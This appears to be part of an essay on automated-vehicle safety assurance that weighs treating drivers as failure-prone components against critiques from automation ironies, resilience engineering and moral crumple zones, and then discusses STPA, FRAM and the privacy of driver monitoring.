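Anyone who cites these documents should give the version. SASWG published *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* in February 2024, but in May 2026 the group's page, Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group*, still presented version 3. AAIP has become the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a partnership between York and Lloyd's Register Foundation. The Centre updated SACE in July 2026. The body of knowledge remains online, but its index still has the July 2019 structure, and York does not state there whether anyone is still adding to it.

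## Is it right to treat a person as a component?

Most methods for arguing that takeovers are safe treat the driver as a component with a task to do and some chance of failing at it. Critics have objected for more than forty years that people do not behave like components.

### Why engineers count people's failures

A crash into roadworks does the same damage whether a sensor or the driver failed, so a risk estimate that leaves out driver failures is too low. Engineers ask how often a brake fails, in what conditions, and what else is likely to fail at the same moment. Treating the driver as a component means asking the same questions about the driver's part of the job. McDermid and colleagues hold that established safety principles still apply to autonomous systems, including the search for single points of failure, where one failure is enough to cause an accident. They also suspect that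 shared control at around Levels 2 and 3 is riskier than Level 4 or 5. Testing that suspicion requires counting people's failures as well as the machine's.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) quotes a journalist who said the designers of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which partially melted down in 1979, had considered everything "except what would happen if the operators intervened anyway". Elish objects to accounts that blame the operators, but the remark also describes a risk analysis that was incomplete because it left out operator intervention.

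Treating a person as a component can be kinder than expecting them to try harder. If a valve sticks one time in fifty, an engineer adds a second valve. An analyst who accepts that drivers miss one takeover request in fifty has the same reason to change the design instead of adding a warning to the manual.

### The skills that automation takes away

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and so automates whatever can be automated. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest, and gets less practice for them. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar processes.

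Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct. After months of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants depended on skills their operators had gained under manual control, and that the next generation of operators would never acquire them.

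Operators also need time to understand what is happening, but the driver of the motorway car gets only 12 seconds. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

Treating a driver as a component is difficult because the system's design changes how reliable the driver is. An analyst cannot take a failure rate from people who drive every day and apply it to people whose cars have driven for them for three years.

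Engineers already deal with hardware that can become unreliable when it isn't used. A standby generator that never runs may not start in a power cut, so hospitals run theirs regularly. Bainbridge similarly suggests that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she would have the machine do it automatically. Where a failure leaves only seconds to respond, she wants a reliable automatic response. If none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the process.

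An airline or shipping company can schedule practice. A car maker could require ten minutes of manual driving every hour, but many customers would resent it. A milder option is to let drivers make small steering corrections without switching off a Level 2 system. In *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found that drivers whose cars allow this were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. That finding concerns what drivers say they would do, and it doesn't show that they keep their skills.

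### Drivers who learn the timing

A failure rate measured before launch can also go out of date because people adapt to the machine. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent Teslas for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation. The volunteers had 90 minutes of training, including an hour on the road. If the car detected no steering force for a while, it displayed a reminder, then sounded alarms, and finally slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

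IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% between the first week and the fourth, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to nudge the wheel. They also spent more time looking away and doing other things around the time of the reminders. A developer who tracked only responses to warnings would have concluded that the drivers were getting better.

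Other IIHS results are similar, though not uniform. Of three groups that borrowed a Volvo with a Level 2 system, two were more distracted in the second half of the month, while the third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that in an earlier study of the same system, the chance that a driver showed disengagement more than doubled over a month. Only ten people drove the Volvo in that earlier study, according to ETSC's *US study shows drivers let their focus slip*.

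Most takeover experiments last an hour or two, which is too short to detect such changes. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own experiment and warns that drivers' adaptations could combine with software updates to produce unforeseen, harmful behaviour.

Level 3 users may look away, so their habits would drift differently. A driver who has had time to spare at the last twenty requests may get into the habit of finishing a sentence before reaching for the wheel. If the median takeover time rises from 3 seconds to 4, with the same spread as in the earlier lognormal example (σ = 0.6), the share of takeovers that last longer than the 8 seconds available rises from 5% to 12%.

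These drivers learned the timing of the check itself, whereas a brake pad's wear does not depend on when its next inspection is due. This limits the defence that people are like brake pads, which also wear and which engineers manage with inspections. Mueller and colleagues give a better argument for the component view. If people learn the limits of a weak safeguard this quickly, they should also learn those of a strict one, so a better design could shape safer habits. In their study, lockouts became less frequent over time, although 12 of the 16 came from a single driver.

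### Rescues that no one requested

An error probability is an estimate of how often a person fails at a defined task. Erik Hollnagel, one of the founders of resilience engineering, argues that this misses most of what people contribute. In his view, work usually goes well because people adjust to conditions that the designers did not foresee, and the same adjustments occasionally cause accidents. Resilience engineering therefore studies successful work as well as failures.

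Drivers of Level 2 cars seem to make such adjustments often. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then used it to simulate one second of human driving during the automated approach before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the remaining distance, than the simulated driver would have been. Many of these drivers had apparently noticed that the car was not braking as they would. Some interventions may have been unnecessary, because the car might have braked a moment later.

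Leaving rescues out of the calculation can lead to a bad design decision. Suppose that over some distance drivers miss 20 takeover requests and correct 200 errors the car had not detected. A designer who knew only about the 20 missed requests might make it harder for drivers to intervene, and so lose many of the 200 corrections.

A safety case that treats the driver as a component can also account for rescues, by estimating how often drivers catch an error without being asked to take over. That rate is hard to estimate because it depends on the total number of errors, and errors that neither the car nor the driver notices leave no record unless they cause a crash.

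Improvisation can also do harm. The control room at Three Mile Island had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor vessel. The operators relied on a misleading indication, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. A safety case can reasonably require clear information and working controls so that people are able to improvise, but it should not claim that improvisation reduces risk in situations it cannot describe.

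In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Frizell and Weir (2024) combine the two views. They call people a critical component of most systems and expect a highly automated warship to rely on its crew for resilience and adaptability. But they warn that the crew may have to take over after battle damage, with little practice and a poor understanding of the situation, perhaps as a secondary duty. The automation may have removed the experience people need to adapt.

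### Duties that move the blame

Giving a person a duty can change who gets the blame for an accident without making the accident less likely. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which made the aircraft stall. When the nose was too high, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning came back when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

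A pilot had responded promptly, so a trial measuring takeover time would have recorded a success. Elish explains that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. The certificate does not cover failures in the interaction between pilot and machine, so the pilot appears to be the only part that malfunctioned. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in this type of highly automated aircraft, and accounts of the crash suggest that loss of skill contributed.

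The public may assign blame in a similar way. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave each of 250 people one of five stories in which a car suddenly required the driver to take over, the driver failed, and the car crashed. On a 100-point scale of responsibility, participants rated the car an estimated 65 points lower than the driver, and the manufacturer an estimated 56 points lower than the driver. They recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash but did not blame them less, even when the driver's mind had wandered.

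People do consider some differences in control when they assign blame. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research in which people were held less responsible at higher levels of automation, partly because they seemed to have less control. Together, these results suggest that the public pays more attention to the kind of car than to what the driver could have done at the time.

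One reply is that giving the driver a duty may be better than leaving nobody responsible. McDermid and Porter, in *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*, describe "responsibility gaps", in which nobody has enough control over a system to answer for it. Removing every duty from the driver could widen such a gap. Elish also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall and that operators are not always blamed. For example, when the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press reports blamed the computer.

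Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, writing on the ethics of autonomous cars, propose that a duty to intervene is legitimate only if the person has a real chance of doing so. This condition is fair, and a developer can apply it to each sentence in a safety case that begins "the driver shall". If adding the sentence changes neither the design nor the evidence, it only gives a court someone to blame, without lowering the risk. Britain's immunity for users-in-charge reduces this problem only until the transition period ends.

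### What 22 projects left out

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme funded 22 demonstrator projects, including Safe-SCAD. Seven covered health and social care, four road vehicles and three shipping. The rest covered manufacturing, aviation, mining, space, farming and quarrying. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, examined how the projects dealt with people. They looked for human-centred methods in each project, then judged where such methods would have helped.

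The reviewers use "human-centred" to mean studying how people, technology, tasks and organisations affect one another. On that definition, only one project had used a method to understand the wider work system. Its researchers observed and interviewed ambulance service staff in Wales before making recommendations about an AI system for emergency calls. Safe-SCAD described its framework as human-centred, but the reviewers disagreed because it concentrated on the driver and the car.

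Consulting users and other stakeholders was among the most common human-centred practices. Only a few projects analysed hazards across people and machines together. In a project on fruit-picking robots, the reviewers could not tell whether the hazard list covered the whole system, and thought some hazards could be missing.

The challenges Preston and colleagues identify include a disengaged driver having to take over and an operator moving from running one ship to supervising several from shore. They recommend a "people map" of everyone a system affects and better education about human-centred methods. Their main proposal is a human-centred assurance framework that fits alongside SACE and York's guidance on machine learning. They have not written it yet, but plan to start from their review and a wider survey of research.

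The review does not show that the narrower projects produced less safe systems. It gives no scoring criteria, and "could have benefited" is the reviewers' judgement. Some projects aimed to solve one technical problem and may not have needed a study of a whole workplace. Still, the criticism comes from York itself, and Habli has worked on several of York's methods.

For the motorway car, the wider system includes the contractor who sets out the cones, the company that updates the map, and an employer who expects e-mails answered within five minutes. All three affect the takeover, but a simulator trial would not include them.

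### One takeover, two other methods

One of the 22 projects applied STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which both cover more than the driver and the car. The two methods reveal different problems in the same takeover.

STPA, the method Monkhouse adapted, starts from control actions that could be unsafe. In the motorway example, one is changing lanes while a lorry is alongside. The analyst then asks why this would seem safe to the driver. Perhaps the lorry arrived while the driver was reading, the takeover message covered the part of the screen that displays nearby traffic, and the lorry was in the blind spot when the driver checked the mirror. The analyst might then require that the message leave the traffic display visible, and that the car warn of a vehicle alongside before it releases the steering.

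In this scenario the car issued its request on time, the sensors worked and the driver responded within 3 seconds. An analyst estimating failure probability from takeover time would count the handover as a success. Frizell and Weir credit Nancy Leveson, who developed the accident model on which STPA is based, with important work on systems that fail even though every part works as designed. But STPA cannot establish how often a lorry is in the blind spot or how many drivers would miss it, and it depends on the analysts thinking of the scenario.

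FRAM, which Hollnagel developed, describes the work as people actually do it. The analyst lists the functions involved and describes six aspects of each: what starts it, what it produces, what must already be true, what resources it uses, what controls it and how much time it has. The next step is to ask how each function normally varies and what happens when several vary together. This invented example uses the takeover that should leave 3 seconds to spare:

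| Function | Plan | On this morning | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car requests a takeover | 12 seconds before the roadworks | 10 seconds, because the contractor put the first cones 60 metres further out | 2 seconds |
| The driver takes over | 5 seconds | 6.5 seconds, because the driver finishes a sentence first | 1.5 seconds |
| The driver changes lanes | 4 seconds | 5 seconds, because a lorry is closing the gap | 1 second |

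The plan has enough slack for any one of these delays, but together they use up 4.5 seconds, so the driver is 1.5 seconds short. Nobody has done anything an analyst would normally call an error. Analysts using FRAM also look at how drivers usually cope, perhaps by braking and moving in behind the lorry. A designer could make that easier by having the car slow down as soon as it issues the request.

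FRAM does not provide a probability either, and it has no natural stopping point, since an analyst can always add another function. Its quality depends on whom the analyst interviews. A model built only from engineers' descriptions would probably omit the fact that the driver finishes a sentence before taking over.

Both methods can improve an estimate of failure probability by showing what a trial has to include. A developer who had done these analyses would put a lorry in the blind spot, count safe lane changes, and vary the request, the task and the traffic together.

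### A requirement on the driver and car together

The objections apply mainly to giving the driver a separate requirement and a fixed failure rate, and much less to analysing the driver's failures. A developer can address several of them by setting one requirement for the driver and car together, such as "No more than 1 in 1,000 takeover requests leads to a collision or forces another road user to brake hard." The developer can then improve the result with an earlier request, a better display or a safer automatic stop. This also keeps responsibility with the company that can change the design.

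Frizell and Weir want designers to treat the ship, its crew and its operating context as one system, and to avoid arrangements in which the machine is in control but a person must rescue it at short notice. McDermid and colleagues similarly favour analysing which functions belong to the person and which to the system, instead of relying on levels of autonomy.

A joint requirement can hide a weak part, as when a good automatic stop conceals the fact that hardly anyone takes over. It also does nothing by itself about drifting habits. The safety case therefore needs to list its assumptions about people, and the developer needs to check them for as long as the cars are in use:

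| Assumption | Data needed | What else the data reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers take over in time | Times of requests and responses, including requests nobody answered | When people drive and, with location, where |
| Drivers look before they steer | Gaze measurements or cabin video | Faces, passengers and phone screens |
| Habits do not drift | Results for the same driver over months, with the software version | A long record of one person's behaviour |
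| The car rarely makes errors without noticing | Road video around interventions without a request | Other road users and number plates |

A large fleet produces enough data to check the joint requirement without cabin video. The illustrative fleet from earlier, with 600,000 requests a year, would have 50,000 a month. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it would usually have between 36 and 64 failures a month. If the rate doubled, it would have about 100, and the change would be obvious within a month. Small groups of drivers are harder to check. If drivers over 80 received 1% of the requests, they would have about six failures a year, and a doubling could take a year or more to detect.

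Counting failures does not explain why they happened. The clips that Wang and Zhou released cover the 10 seconds before and after each disengagement, but they show only the road, so they cannot show whether the driver checked a mirror. If the driver never notices an error, there is no disengagement and so no clip. Mueller's team could see what drivers were doing because its cars recorded the driver's face, sound in the cabin and the car's location, and trained staff labelled the video frame by frame. That study had fourteen volunteers, but a manufacturer would be asking every customer to accept the same recording.

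### What drivers could object to

Drivers have good reasons to object to being recorded. Location records can reveal a medical appointment or a place of worship. Cabin cameras also record passengers and people who borrow the car, who may never have agreed to it. A customer who has to accept recording to use a feature they have already paid for has little choice.

The recordings could also strengthen the moral crumple zone. A manufacturer that collects gaze data to test its safety case may later use the same data in court to show that a driver looked away. Drivers who expect this might cover the camera or refuse to take part, which would bias the data. A rule that kept monitoring data out of liability decisions would help, but it could also deprive an injured person of evidence.

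To reduce the intrusion, the car could process the video itself, send the manufacturer only a summary, such as "looked at the road for 2.1 seconds before steering", and delete the images. But if the camera misjudges where the driver is looking, as Ford's apparently did in the Philadelphia crash, the summary will be wrong too. A manufacturer could check the summaries against full video from a smaller group of paid volunteers, though people who know somebody will watch the recording may drive more carefully than everyone else.
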